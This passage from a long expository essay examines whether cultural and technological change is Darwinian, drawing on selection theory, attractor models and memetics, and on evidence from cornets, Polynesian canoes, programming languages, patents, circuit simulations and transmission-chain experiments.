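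Experiments show that transmission alone can greatly change what people pass on. In a transmission chain, one person learns something, such as a story or an artificial language, and reproduces it for the next person, who does the same. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection is impossible, yet Nettle reports that regular grammar and common musical rhythms emerge within a few rounds. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured both selection and transmission using disgusting stories. They found that people were more inclined to choose these stories and also to keep the disgusting parts when retelling them. The chains support Nettle's doubts about selection, but they may overstate the case against it, since real learners can usually hear a song more than once and choose whom to learn it from.

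The equation can also separate levels of selection. In Lewontin's mould, for example, one kind of particle spreads inside cells at the expense of others, but moulds full of it die. The equation's first term splits into selection between groups and selection between individuals within them. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses this division to analyse simulated communities that share resources.

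The Price equation describes a change that has already happened and does not predict anything. Applying it to ideas requires knowing who learned from whom and how much, which is very hard to find out. The equivalent information for bacteria, which cells descended from which, is easy to get.

### Units and laws of inheritance

Lewontin and the historian Joseph Fracchia made this difficulty central to their objection in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999). Genetics has units and rules, such as a child receiving half its genes from each parent, that let biologists calculate how fast a trait will spread. Nobody has shown what counts as one unit of a religion, or what share of people's beliefs come from parents, schools or conquerors. Fracchia and Lewontin argued that without such rules, a story about cultural selection can fit any outcome. They also complained that models of individuals passing traits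 to one another leave out institutions and power.

The objection is consistent with Lewontin's earlier view that inheritance can be cultural, because selection could be possible even if no one can use it to explain a particular history.

One reply is that Darwin's theory was useful long before anyone knew the laws of heredity. Another comes from mathematical models of cultural change, which *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) traces to the 1970s and 1980s. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture without assuming a single law of inheritance. They wrote down many possible rules, such as learning from parents, following the majority or imitating the successful, and worked out how each would change a population. This answers the charge that no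 theory is possible, but researchers still have to find out which rule people follow in each case. The philosopher Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, sees reasons to doubt how much such models add to what social scientists could explain without them.

Nettle raises a harder problem about units. Person A suggests an idea, B drafts a paper on it, A sees a flaw, and B changes the argument. Each has influenced the other, so neither is the ancestor, and it makes no sense to count either one's descendants. Counting performances of a song instead of people avoids this problem, because an earlier performance can affect a later one but not the reverse. But people are then only the environment in which songs evolve, and no longer have a second inheritance of their own. A performance may also draw on hundreds of earlier ones, as well as on films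 and street noise, and Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that where there are too many parents, there are no parents at all.

### Ideas rebuilt in each mind

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber disputes the assumption that people copy ideas. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, point out that the mechanism of heredity was hidden from Darwin, but anyone can watch people learn. A child can imitate the sound of the word *dog* but cannot observe its meaning, and has to work out from a few examples that it covers terriers and spaniels but not cats. A student who sees a spelling mistake on a lecturer's slide writes the word correctly in her notes, whereas a copying machine would reproduce the mistake, and it would spread to other people's notes.

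Yet cultures are stable, which Sperber explains by saying that people rebuild ideas in similar ways. Children hear *red* applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes one region of the colour range stand out, so they end up with nearly the same idea of a typical red. Claidière and colleagues call such a point of convergence an attractor. Attractors can come from human psychology, the environment, or culture itself.

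Claidière and colleagues use two pronunciations of *data* to show how attraction differs from selection. In their model, each "dar-ta" leads to five more "dar-tas" and each "day-ta" to five more "day-tas", so neither reproduces itself better than the other. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four "day-tas", because "day-ta" suits English speakers better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of a "dar-ta". "Day-ta" starts as one utterance in a thousand and levels off at 86 per cent. If each form produced only its own kind, the same calculation would describe ordinary selection, so they treat selection as a special case of attraction.

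Joseph Henrich and Boyd answered Sperber in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002) with models that need no replicators. If people never copy an idea exactly, but two strong attractors draw each person's version close to one or the other, the population will contain two distinct types, the discrete units that culture seemed to lack. Which type a learner ends up with depends largely on whom the learner listened to, so even weak preferences for some teachers over others will decide which type spreads.

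Henrich and Boyd also showed that a population can pass on beliefs accurately even when its individual members learn them inaccurately. Suppose a learner misunderstands any one teacher 20 per cent of the time. If five teachers hold the same belief and the learner adopts what most of them seem to be saying, the learner gets the belief wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, provided the misunderstandings are independent. Von Neumann had used the same method to get reliable answers from unreliable machines.

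These models show that selection does not need faithful copying, but the first works only if there are at least two attractors. If everyone would arrive at the same idea whatever they heard, as with typical red, there are no alternatives for selection to act on. How often this happens in culture is an empirical question. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) defends Sperber's side. It argues that transmission relies mainly on argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, whose purpose may not be to reproduce anything faithfully.

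The two camps met in Santa Fe in 2014 at a workshop that Dennett convened. Godfrey-Smith reports in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop* that much of the disagreement was about how well people understand what they are doing. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think individuals understand their tools poorly, so good designs must build up through accurate transmission and selection, and a population can be smarter than any of its members. If people understand their tools well enough, good designs can recur and improve without that process, because each user can see what is good about them.

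### More or less Darwinian

Godfrey-Smith argues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that culture can evolve by natural selection to a greater or lesser degree. He calls any collection of things that can evolve this way a Darwinian population. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he arranges such populations along a spectrum from clear, or "paradigm", cases to marginal ones. Several features determine how close a population is to the clear cases. Bacteria and bicycle designs compare on these features roughly as follows.

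| Feature | Bacteria | Bicycle designs |
|---|---|---|
| How closely do descendants resemble their sources? | Almost exactly | Fairly closely, with deliberate changes |
| How much variation is there? | Plenty | Plenty in 1880, less after the Rover |
| Does success depend on a member's own features? | Largely | Partly; price and advertising also count |
| Do small changes have small effects on success? | Often | Often, though one new part can transform a design |
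| Does one member's success come at another's expense? | When food is short | When buyers choose between them |

Godfrey-Smith's point about small effects matters because selection improves things gradually. A population can move towards a better design one step at a time if similar variants do about equally well, but earlier gains are no guide to the next step if every small change leads to unpredictable success or failure.

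At Santa Fe he suggested three other scales, on which culture is more Darwinian when people understand little of what they make, when no central authority directs change, and when change comes in small steps. By these standards, folk songs are much closer to organisms than a state space programme is. He added that a highly centralised society can still learn by trial and error, but it then resembles a single learning animal more than an evolving population.

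This approach turns a dispute about words into questions that evidence can answer. It leaves open how far a population can be from the clear cases before Darwin's theory stops being useful, and Nettle sets a stricter limit than many. He would reserve "Darwinian" for cases where ancestors and descendants are easy to identify and selection produces much of the design. In his view, Lamarck's theory was different because it attributed the design to the transmission term.

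### What became of memetics

Memetics was an attempt to study culture as Dawkins had described it, with memes in the place of genes. The *Journal of Memetics* began in 1997, and the psychologist Susan Blackmore brought the field to a wide public with *The Meme Machine* (1999). Memetics depended on culture meeting the strictest standard in the debate, faithful replication, and its supporters never agreed on what the unit was. Robert Aunger, who edited a book on the subject in 2000, acknowledged that the comparison with genes had not proved productive. The journal closed in 2005. Bruce Edmonds wrote in one of its last articles that memetics was a short-lived fad that had obscured more than it explained.

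The study of cultural evolution went on without memetics, mostly in the tradition of Boyd and Richerson, whose models work with or without replicators. Godfrey-Smith expects people to keep talking informally about memes when describing change in which people understand little of what they pass on. He would not apply the word to everything that recurs in a culture, since that would make it meaningless.

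In 2009 Blackmore proposed that technology had given rise to a third kind of replicator, after genes and memes. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), whose author had once firmly believed in memes, dismissed her article as handwaving. But her proposal avoids one of the main weaknesses of memetics, which is that people rebuild the ideas they hear instead of copying them. Computers copy files exactly.

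### Selection without reproduction

Lewontin's conditions assume that things have offspring, an assumption some biologists and philosophers have questioned. W. Ford Doolittle proposed that natural selection could act on things that never reproduce and differ only in how long they last. According to *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, members of such a population may pick up changes that help them survive, and members without those changes disappear sooner. Godfrey-Smith, who regards survival alone as little more than culling, called this kind of selection "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

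Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) offered a stronger case in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. They simulated small environments, such as rock pores in a hot spring on the sea floor, that produce two kinds of unit, A and B. The units never copy themselves, but each A changes its surroundings in a way that makes them more likely to produce A's later. At regular intervals an extinction wipes out every A and B, leaving only the changes to the surroundings.

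In one run, the environment initially made B's at twice the rate of A's. With unlimited raw materials, A's still made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions. In another run, A's began in only one of 100 linked environments, and at each extinction a unit had a 1 per cent chance of drifting into a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. A's dominated the whole grid after 20 extinctions and had almost entirely replaced B's after 35, although each B lasted twice as long. But when B's lasted twice as long and could also change their surroundings, half as strongly as A's, the two kinds settled at similar numbers.

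Papale and colleagues conclude that selection needs variation in fitness and what they call memory, meaning some stability over time in the make-up of the population. Memory can come from parental inheritance or from a lasting change to the environment. No A is the parent of any particular later A, and the extinctions ensure that none survives to influence the next generation directly. This weakens the objection that the A's do reproduce, using the environment as their copying machine much as genes use a cell. The usual form of the Price equation does not apply, because there are no parents whose copies one could count.

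If Papale and colleagues are right, a song or a tool with too many parents to trace may still belong to a population that evolves by natural selection. Suppose a town scrapped all its cars but kept its petrol stations and repair shops. Most of the cars people bought next would run on petrol, because the old cars had left behind stations and shops that suited petrol cars. Papale and colleagues mention social institutions and corporations as possible examples but did not model any.

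Papale and colleagues began their simulations with A's and B's and never added a third kind. The simulations explain how an existing variant can become common without reproduction, but not how a long series of small improvements could produce an eye or a bicycle. The researchers say that explaining such origins would require new variation to accumulate, and they leave that to future models.

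## Testing the comparison on the record of tools and inventions

If new designs descend from older ones as species do, museums, catalogues and patent files should show it. Closely related designs should share features that more distant ones lack, and the lines of descent should branch like a tree.

### Tools arranged as a tree

In 1875 the British army officer Augustus Pitt-Rivers, then called Lane Fox, published a diagram of Australian weapons with a plain stick at the centre. Rows of weapons lead outwards from the stick in small steps to boomerangs, clubs, shields and throwing sticks. Pitt-Rivers took the growth of plants as his model and wrote that continuity and bifurcation "are principles of universal application".

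He had no dates to go on, because people were still using all these weapons. He put the simple forms first because he assumed that people had made them first, so his diagram cannot show that weapons develop from simple to complex.

The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber questioned whether cultures branch as species do. In his textbook *Anthropology* (1948) he drew the tree of life, whose branches stay apart once they fork, beside a tree of culture, whose branches also grow back together because peoples keep learning from one another.

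George Basalla, a historian of technology, defended the comparison at length in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that every new artefact starts from an existing one, even when it looks like a stroke of genius. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had a forerunner in an Indian machine with rollers, and the inventors of barbed wire imitated thorny hedges. Basalla accepted that branches of technology merge, as when the motor car joined the petrol engine to the bicycle and the horse-drawn carriage. His examples show that designs have ancestors, but because he chose them himself, they don't show how often branches merge.

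### How to infer a family tree

Biologists infer family trees from the changes that copies accumulate. The biochemists Howe and Windram point out that scribes copy manuscripts much as cells copy genes, with occasional errors that later copies repeat. Suppose four manuscripts of a lost book contain these errors:

| Manuscript | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Error 4 | Error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
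| A | yes | yes | | | |
| B | yes | yes | | | yes |
| C | | | yes | yes | yes |
| D | | | yes | yes | |

If a tree pairs A with B and C with D, errors 1 to 4 need one slip of the pen each, but error 5 must have happened twice, which makes six slips. If a tree pairs B with C, error 5 needs only one slip, but each of the others needs two, which makes nine. Maximum parsimony is the method of choosing the tree with the fewest changes, so it pairs A with B. Correct passages don't help to choose between the trees, because any copy could have them from the original.

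Now suppose that C's scribe also copied from B. If only error 5 came from B, the method still finds the right tree. But if five errors came from B, the right tree needs 14 slips and the wrong one 13, so the method picks the wrong tree, and nothing in the result shows the mistake.

Biologists have the same problem with genes that pass between species. *PhyloNet* (Than, Ruths and Nakhleh, 2008) describes software that draws networks, in which a branch can have more than one parent. Networks are more realistic than trees but harder to prove wrong, because a network with enough cross-links will fit almost any set of features.

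Trees work best where borrowing is rare. Linguists build them from about 200 basic words, such as those for *mother* and *sun*, which languages seldom borrow, as Crafa (2015) explains in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*. Researchers can then test the tree against other evidence. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes a study by Currie and colleagues, who used a tree of languages to infer that an early Pacific society had no political unit larger than the local community. Archaeologists have found only small settlements from that society, which fits this inference. Tools have no obvious equivalent of the basic words, because there is no obvious set of parts that toolmakers do not copy from one another.

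Researchers can do this work without settling the dispute over memes, since the psychologists Russell Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that descent with modification does not require them.

### Cornets

The American palaeontologist Niles Eldredge proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium with Stephen Jay Gould in 1972. It holds that species stay much the same for most of their existence and change mainly in short bursts, when new species split off. Eldredge also collects cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets. Cornets make a good test because researchers can check an evolutionary tree of them against the history recorded in surviving instruments, catalogues and patents.

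According to the blog post *Cornets* (2013), Eldredge's first tree covered 36 cornets and used 17 features. It looked more like a bush, with the same new features appearing on many branches at about the same time, because makers copied one another. For example, around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. British makers soon adopted the change, and manufacturers then added it to an older, cheaper kind of cornet they still made. The equivalent in biology would be lizards acquiring feathers after birds had evolved them.

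Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets in 2007. They computed one tree from overall similarity, others by parsimony, and a network with cross-links between branches. They then drew the cross-links onto the similarity tree and kept only those supported by at least one feature in the parsimony trees. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat this procedure. The procedure may also show too little borrowing, because it starts from a tree and adds only the links that pass a further check. But Eldredge's main conclusion, that most methods for reconstructing biological history do not suit manufactured things, does not depend on these details, because the written record shows that makers copied their rivals.

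Cornets also differ from species in that a design can be revived after it dies out. Courtois's design dominated the market from the 1850s and nearly disappeared around 1900, apparently because buyers wanted something that looked modern, but makers have since revived it. A cornet maker can work from old instruments and drawings, whereas an extinct species leaves no living cells from which to start again.

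### Polynesian canoes

Buyers may favour a cornet that plays no better than its rivals, but canoes are tested more strictly by use at sea. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, quote the French philosopher Alain, who observed in 1908 that every boat is a copy of another boat. A very badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and Alain concluded that the sea itself shapes boats. Asa Gray, in his own comparison of boats with species, had described people as doing the choosing.

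Rogers and Ehrlich used a survey from the 1930s to record which of 134 features appeared in the traditional canoes of Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. They classed 96 features as functional, such as the way builders attached the outrigger, a float that steadies the hull. The other 38 were symbolic, such as carved figureheads. To measure the distance between each pair of island groups, they divided the number of features that only one group had by the number that at least one had. If one group has six features and another has five, with four in common, then three of the seven features belong to only one group, and the distance is 3/7, or 0.43.

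The distances were generally smaller for functional features than for symbolic ones. To see whether chance could explain this, Rogers and Ehrlich reassigned the two labels at random 10,000 times, and a difference as large as the real one came up only 56 times. They concluded that functional features had changed more slowly because canoes with worse designs lost more people or caught fewer fish. Similarly, the proteins that matter most to an organism tend to change slowly, since most changes to them do harm.

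This explanation is plausible, since voyaging was dangerous, with death rates of around half in some models. But the test compares two rates of change without showing what caused either. Rogers and Ehrlich accept that builders may have kept good designs because they understood their value. They also suggest that decoration changed quickly because neighbouring peoples wanted to look different. If so, the gap might come from fast change in decoration rather than slow change in engineering. *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania* (Beheim and Bell, 2011) reports that critics had called the result ambiguous for similar reasons.

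Beheim and Bell revised the list to 65 features and compared 27 statistical models that predicted which island groups would have each one. Some models used the order in which people settled the islands, some used the local environment, and some used both. Across all the features, models that used both received 99 per cent of the statistical weight, a measure of how well a model predicts compared with its rivals. Knowing which islands later traded with each other did little to improve the predictions. None of the models explained decoration well.

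Both ancestry and environment shaped New Zealand's canoes. Polynesian settlers brought outriggers and double hulls, which kept narrow canoes from capsizing. New Zealand's trees were large enough for a stable single hull, and both devices eventually disappeared. Māori builders dropped the old words for outrigger parts or gave them new meanings. The simpler canoe came last, whereas Pitt-Rivers would have placed it first.

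It is less clear whether canoe designs also branched like a tree. *Inferring population histories using cultural data* (Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich, 2009) reports signs that settlers carried only part of their parent society's designs to each new island, but also signs of exchange and migration. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that neither structural nor decorative variation fits a family tree. These findings are compatible, since settlers can bring designs from home and later copy their neighbours. In the 2008 study, island groups with similar functional features were no more likely than others to have similar decoration. Builders evidently did not pass down canoe designs as complete packages, so different parts of the same boat may have different histories.

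### Programming languages

Valverde and Solé (2014), in *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, looked for a family tree of programming languages. They used Wikipedia's records of which languages had influenced which, measured the similarity between languages with a method like the one Amazon uses to recommend products, and extracted a simpler "backbone" from the network of influences. The backbone recovered the main families that programmers recognise. The study also found much borrowing and an uneven pace of change, with clusters of new languages appearing when designers combined parts of older ones to serve new uses. Valverde and Solé compared these clusters to punctuated equilibrium.

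The evidence consists of influences that Wikipedia's editors thought worth recording, so some of the bursts may reflect the editors' interests. Crafa thinks the trees may also understate borrowing. She raises a more basic problem with defining the population. If a language is like a species, the programs written in it seem to be its members, but a program that breaks the rules of Java doesn't run at all, so the members cannot vary in the way that natural selection requires. This problem is smaller if the population consists of whole languages, which differ from one another and compete for programmers. But that population is small, and Crafa notes that the people who design new languages often help decide which ones succeed.

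Bursts of change also occur outside technology. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, report that change in proteins, cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) and Indo-European languages often speeds up when one lineage splits in two. Archaeologists have begun to apply similar statistical methods to tools. Matzig (2024), in *A macroevolutionary analysis of European Late Upper Palaeolithic stone tool shape*, used them on stone tools from the end of the last Ice Age. According to PaleoSynthesis' page on the study, archaeologists had mostly relied on parsimony and lists of separate features, which limits what they can do with an evolutionary tree. The newer methods compare many possible trees by their probability and can also estimate how evolution proceeded.

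The bursts among programming languages may have a different cause, however. Valverde and Solé link these bursts to new combinations of existing parts, which join lineages instead of splitting them.

### Combinatorial evolution

The economist W. Brian Arthur made such combinations the centre of his theory. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009) he argued that Darwin's gradual modification explains how an existing technology improves, but not how a radically new one arises. Small changes to a piston engine could not produce a jet engine. In Arthur's account, new technologies combine existing ones and can then become components of others. He called this combinatorial evolution. It also requires people to harness new natural phenomena, as the first radio engineers did with electromagnetic waves.

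Radio was developed by combining earlier inventions. As Arthur and Polak (2004) describe in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, engineers built an amplifier in 1912 from the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, and other available parts. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces steady waves, and the two together made possible a circuit that shifts signals from one frequency to another. With these circuits and standard parts, engineers could build the transmitters and receivers that led to broadcasting. Arthur and Polak credit earlier writers, including the sociologist William Ogburn in 1922, with the basic idea that new technologies are built from existing ones.

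Arthur and Wolfgang Polak used a computer simulation to test whether combination could build complicated things from simple ones. They simulated only logic circuits, because a computer can check exactly how a circuit behaves. As Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, a computer could hardly judge whether a cross between papermaking and the Haber process, which makes ammonia, would do anything useful.

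The world began with one component, a NAND gate, which takes two signals and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Feeding the same signal into both inputs reverses it, which makes a NOT circuit. Adding a NOT after a NAND makes an AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The computer had to find such arrangements by chance, in three repeated steps:

1. It picked up to a dozen existing components and wired them together at random.
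2. It compared the results with a list of wanted functions, such as adding two numbers.
3. If a circuit came closer to a wanted function than any earlier one, or did the same job more cheaply, it replaced the earlier circuit and became a component for later ones.

The most complicated function they mention is an 8-bit adder, which adds two numbers of eight binary digits each. Its 16 inputs can be combined in 65,536 ways, and it must give the right nine-digit answer for each. More than 10^177,554 different functions have that many inputs and outputs, so a blind search would be hopeless. But the computer found the adder within 64,000 steps when it could first build smaller circuits that were useful in their own right.

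| List of wanted functions | Result |
|---|---|
| Many kinds of function | In some runs, no 4-bit adder until after 675,000 steps |
| Only functions useful for adding | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The adding list without the full adder | Not even a 2-bit adder in a million steps |

The full adder adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column, and larger adders need one for most columns. When there was no reason to keep a full adder, the computer did not get even as far as the 2-bit adder. A partly correct design could also help, such as a circuit that got two of the three digits of a 2-bit sum right and became part of a working adder. Richard Lenski and colleagues had found that evolving computer programs also depended on useful intermediate steps.

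The order of discovery mattered too. In one run, the computer found a circuit for the logical operation "implies" before it found the simpler NOT. Many later circuits used the "implies" circuit until simpler parts replaced it. When a new circuit made an old one useless, the old one's components sometimes had no remaining use and disappeared too. Most of these collapses were small, but a few were large. Arthur and Polak compare them to the decline of carriage making and blacksmithing when motor vehicles replaced horses.

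Arthur's theory is a rival to gradual descent, but his simulation still relies on selection. It varied circuits blindly, selected which to keep, and reused the successful parts in later circuits. The main difference from bacteria in a flask is that one circuit could have up to a dozen parents from unrelated lines. Arthur and Polak also specified the wanted functions in detail themselves, much as breeders choose which traits to select for. They acknowledge that real inventors rarely combine parts at random and that nobody lists needs in advance. Their experiment shows that useful small steps can add up to something complicated, but it does not explain where the demand for those steps comes from.

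### Two centuries of patents

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used United States patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how inventions combine elements. Patent examiners label the new elements of each invention with one or more of about 161,000 codes, and when they introduce a new code, they also apply it to older patents. If five patents carry the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E, they contain five codes but four distinct combinations, because the third patent repeats the second.

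Of the patents, 77 per cent carried at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12 per cent by the end of the period. The number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply. The number of new combinations kept pace with patents throughout, with about 60 per cent of patents introducing a new combination and the rest reusing an old one.

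Inventors could keep finding new combinations because there are so many. The 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs and nearly 700 trillion sets of three. But inventors did not search these at random. A few codes and combinations appeared again and again, while most were rare. Older codes were no more popular than newer ones, so age did not explain the difference.

These figures support Arthur's view that inventors mostly work with existing parts, but they also support Basalla's. Patents that repeat an old combination are often improvements to existing inventions. Many new combinations are also modest, because their codes come from the same broad class of technology. This was true of about half the patents with several codes before 1930 and about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, and the share has returned to about half in recent years. Even the patent on recombinant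 DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

The codes are an imperfect measure of invention. They label only what is new in a patent, so a machine with hundreds of familiar parts may have a single code. The slowdown after 1870 may partly reflect how examiners classify technology, since they can describe something unfamiliar with either a new code or several old ones. Patents also record which combinations inventors tried and protected, not which ones succeeded. The study is therefore much better evidence of where variants come from than of which ones spread.

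### Borrowing in biology

Kroeber's tree of life, with branches that never rejoin, fits mammals and birds fairly well but bacteria poorly. A bacterium can pick up genes from a neighbour of a different species, and many disease-causing bacteria have acquired drug resistance this way. In *Networks of Lexical Borrowing and Lateral Gene Transfer in Language and Genome Evolution*, List, Nelson-Sathi and colleagues (2013) describe this exchange as an integral source of natural variation in bacteria. They think that studies of language trees may likewise underestimate borrowing.

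Plants and animals have mixed ancestry too. Bread wheat contains the chromosomes of three kinds of wild grass. All animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, which supply most of their energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Barricelli tried to imitate this kind of merger with his numbers. A commentator in Science Media Centre's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* notes signs that several other groups of bacteria also contributed genes to the first complex cells. The commentator warns that gene transfer makes it hard to say exactly which groups took part, much as copying between makers makes the ancestry of cornets hard to trace.

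Tools and organisms therefore differ in how much they borrow, and in this respect cornets are closer to bacteria than bacteria are to birds. Bacteria can even take up DNA from dead cells, much as makers can copy an instrument that is no longer made. But a maker who wants a better grip can search rivals' catalogues for one, whereas a bacterium cannot search for the gene it needs.

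## Experiments on how tools improve, with and without understanding

Many critics since Edith Penrose have thought that the comparison with evolution fails because inventors, unlike bacteria, can foresee what will work. But foresight varies in degree, and researchers have found several ways to measure how much people have.

### A wheel on a track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi asked students in Lille to improve a wheel. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. Students chose an arrangement on a computer, and an experimenter set the weights and let the wheel roll one metre down a sloping track. The wheel rolls faster if its weights are near the axle, because it is easier to set spinning, and if it starts with more weight high up and towards the front, because it gets a better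 push from gravity.

The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five trials and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last trial rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their trials, students looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair was faster, or whether there was no difference. The first students in the chains got 4.6 answers right on average and the last students 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

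In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received both principles, while 32 received one and 18 received something irrelevant. Those who inherited one principle did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that would have helped them learn it.

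Derex and colleagues concluded that people can improve a tool over generations by keeping small changes that help, without knowing why they work. But the variation was not blind, since most students had useful hunches, such as keeping the wheel balanced or putting more weight high and forward, even when they could not explain them. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), Derex and Boyd had compared how well people and simple learning programs made virtual tools. They found that reasoning mattered a good deal for producing innovations, although groups made more complex tools than anyone could make alone in the same time.

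### Does understanding do the work?

The psychologist François Osiurak, who thinks people improve tools mainly by reasoning about how they work, noticed that "no difference" was always a wrong answer on the test, as he recalls in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those marks. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, therefore rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed.

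*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster, and scores on the test of paired wheels did not keep pace. But the theories that participants wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues attribute the lagging scores to the test, which asked participants to compare wheels after they had practised building them. They also doubt that the task reveals much about early toolmaking, since participants moved sliders on a screen and could not invent anything new.

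The critics have good evidence that people learn about a tool while they improve it. It is harder to show that the learning causes the improvement, because someone who inherits a fast wheel with its weights near the axle can write "keep the weights near the axle" just by describing it. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues came closer in a later experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, which gave each participant only partial or degraded information about the previous wheel, so copying alone was not enough. Speed and understanding both rose, and the solutions grew more alike over the generations. Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber would call this attraction, since people who had to rebuild the wheel for themselves arrived at similar designs.

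Understanding may matter more when conditions change. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes a fishing game in which chains of players passed messages to their successors. When the rules stayed the same, players mostly passed on which bait to use. When the rules changed, the chains came to pass on which fish to aim for, advice that stayed useful even when the right bait was different. But only the chains with fixed rules improved their results over six generations.

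### Theories that mislead

People can also focus their trials on the wrong things. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field with blue, yellow and red nutrients that cost 2, 6 and 10 units. The colours made no difference to the plants, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 units. Participants worked in chains of four generations. Before starting, each person in the later generations saw the scores and written advice of three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

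In half the chains, all the plants were grey, and scores rose by about 17 points a generation. In the other half, the plants were coloured, and many people matched the nutrients to the colours, giving red to red plants and a mixture of blue and red to purple ones. This approach cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores in these chains did not reliably improve.

Selection was about equally strong in both groups. People chose the predecessor with the highest score 72 per cent of the time when the plants were grey and 78 per cent when they were coloured. But 78 per cent of the solutions that people tried with grey plants were unique, against 52 per cent with coloured plants. People with coloured plants shared a false theory that narrowed their search in a way blind variation would not have, and choosing the best of the remaining solutions could not make up for it.

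### Tweaks and leaps

Programming contests offer evidence from skilled people working on harder problems than those in laboratory tasks. From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran week-long contests, each on a problem too difficult to solve exactly in that time. Once an entry was scored, everyone could see, copy and change its code. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*.

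Miu and colleagues measured how similar two entries were by doubling the number of lines they shared and dividing by the total number of lines in both. If an entry of 80 lines and one of 120 lines share 60 lines, their similarity is 120/200, or 0.6. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leading entry at the time. They called small changes to the leader "tweaks" and very different entries "leaps".

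| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio among all entries | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Ratio among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Average gain when an entry took the lead | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

Gains are measured on a scale that makes the contests comparable. A leap was five to eight times less likely than a tweak to take the lead, but it gained about eleven times as much when it did. There was one successful leap for every 16 successful tweaks. On these averages, the leap adds 0.0033 and the 16 tweaks together add 0.0048, so leaps supplied roughly two-fifths of the progress.

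The contestants were not working blindly, since they were programmers with a stated problem, yet only about 6 per cent of entries beat the leader. Some of the rest may have been experiments that were not expected to win, but skilled people were still often wrong about what would work, or could not find anything that did. Progress came from the whole population, since a typical entry took its lines from only two or three recent entries, but those lines went back to 49 original sources on average.

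Copying the leader also had a drawback, because the entries became more alike as each contest went on. In a second study of the contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found that progress came mainly from people who switched between copying and innovating, and less from those who always did one or the other.

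### Costs that fall with experience

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that every doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour needed for each one by the same fraction. This pattern, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, has the form

cost = a × y^(−w)

where y is the number of units made so far, a is a constant and w sets how fast the cost falls. A common value of w is about 0.32, which means that each doubling brings the cost down to 80 per cent of what it was. If the 100th unit costs £100, the 200th costs £80 and the 400th £64.

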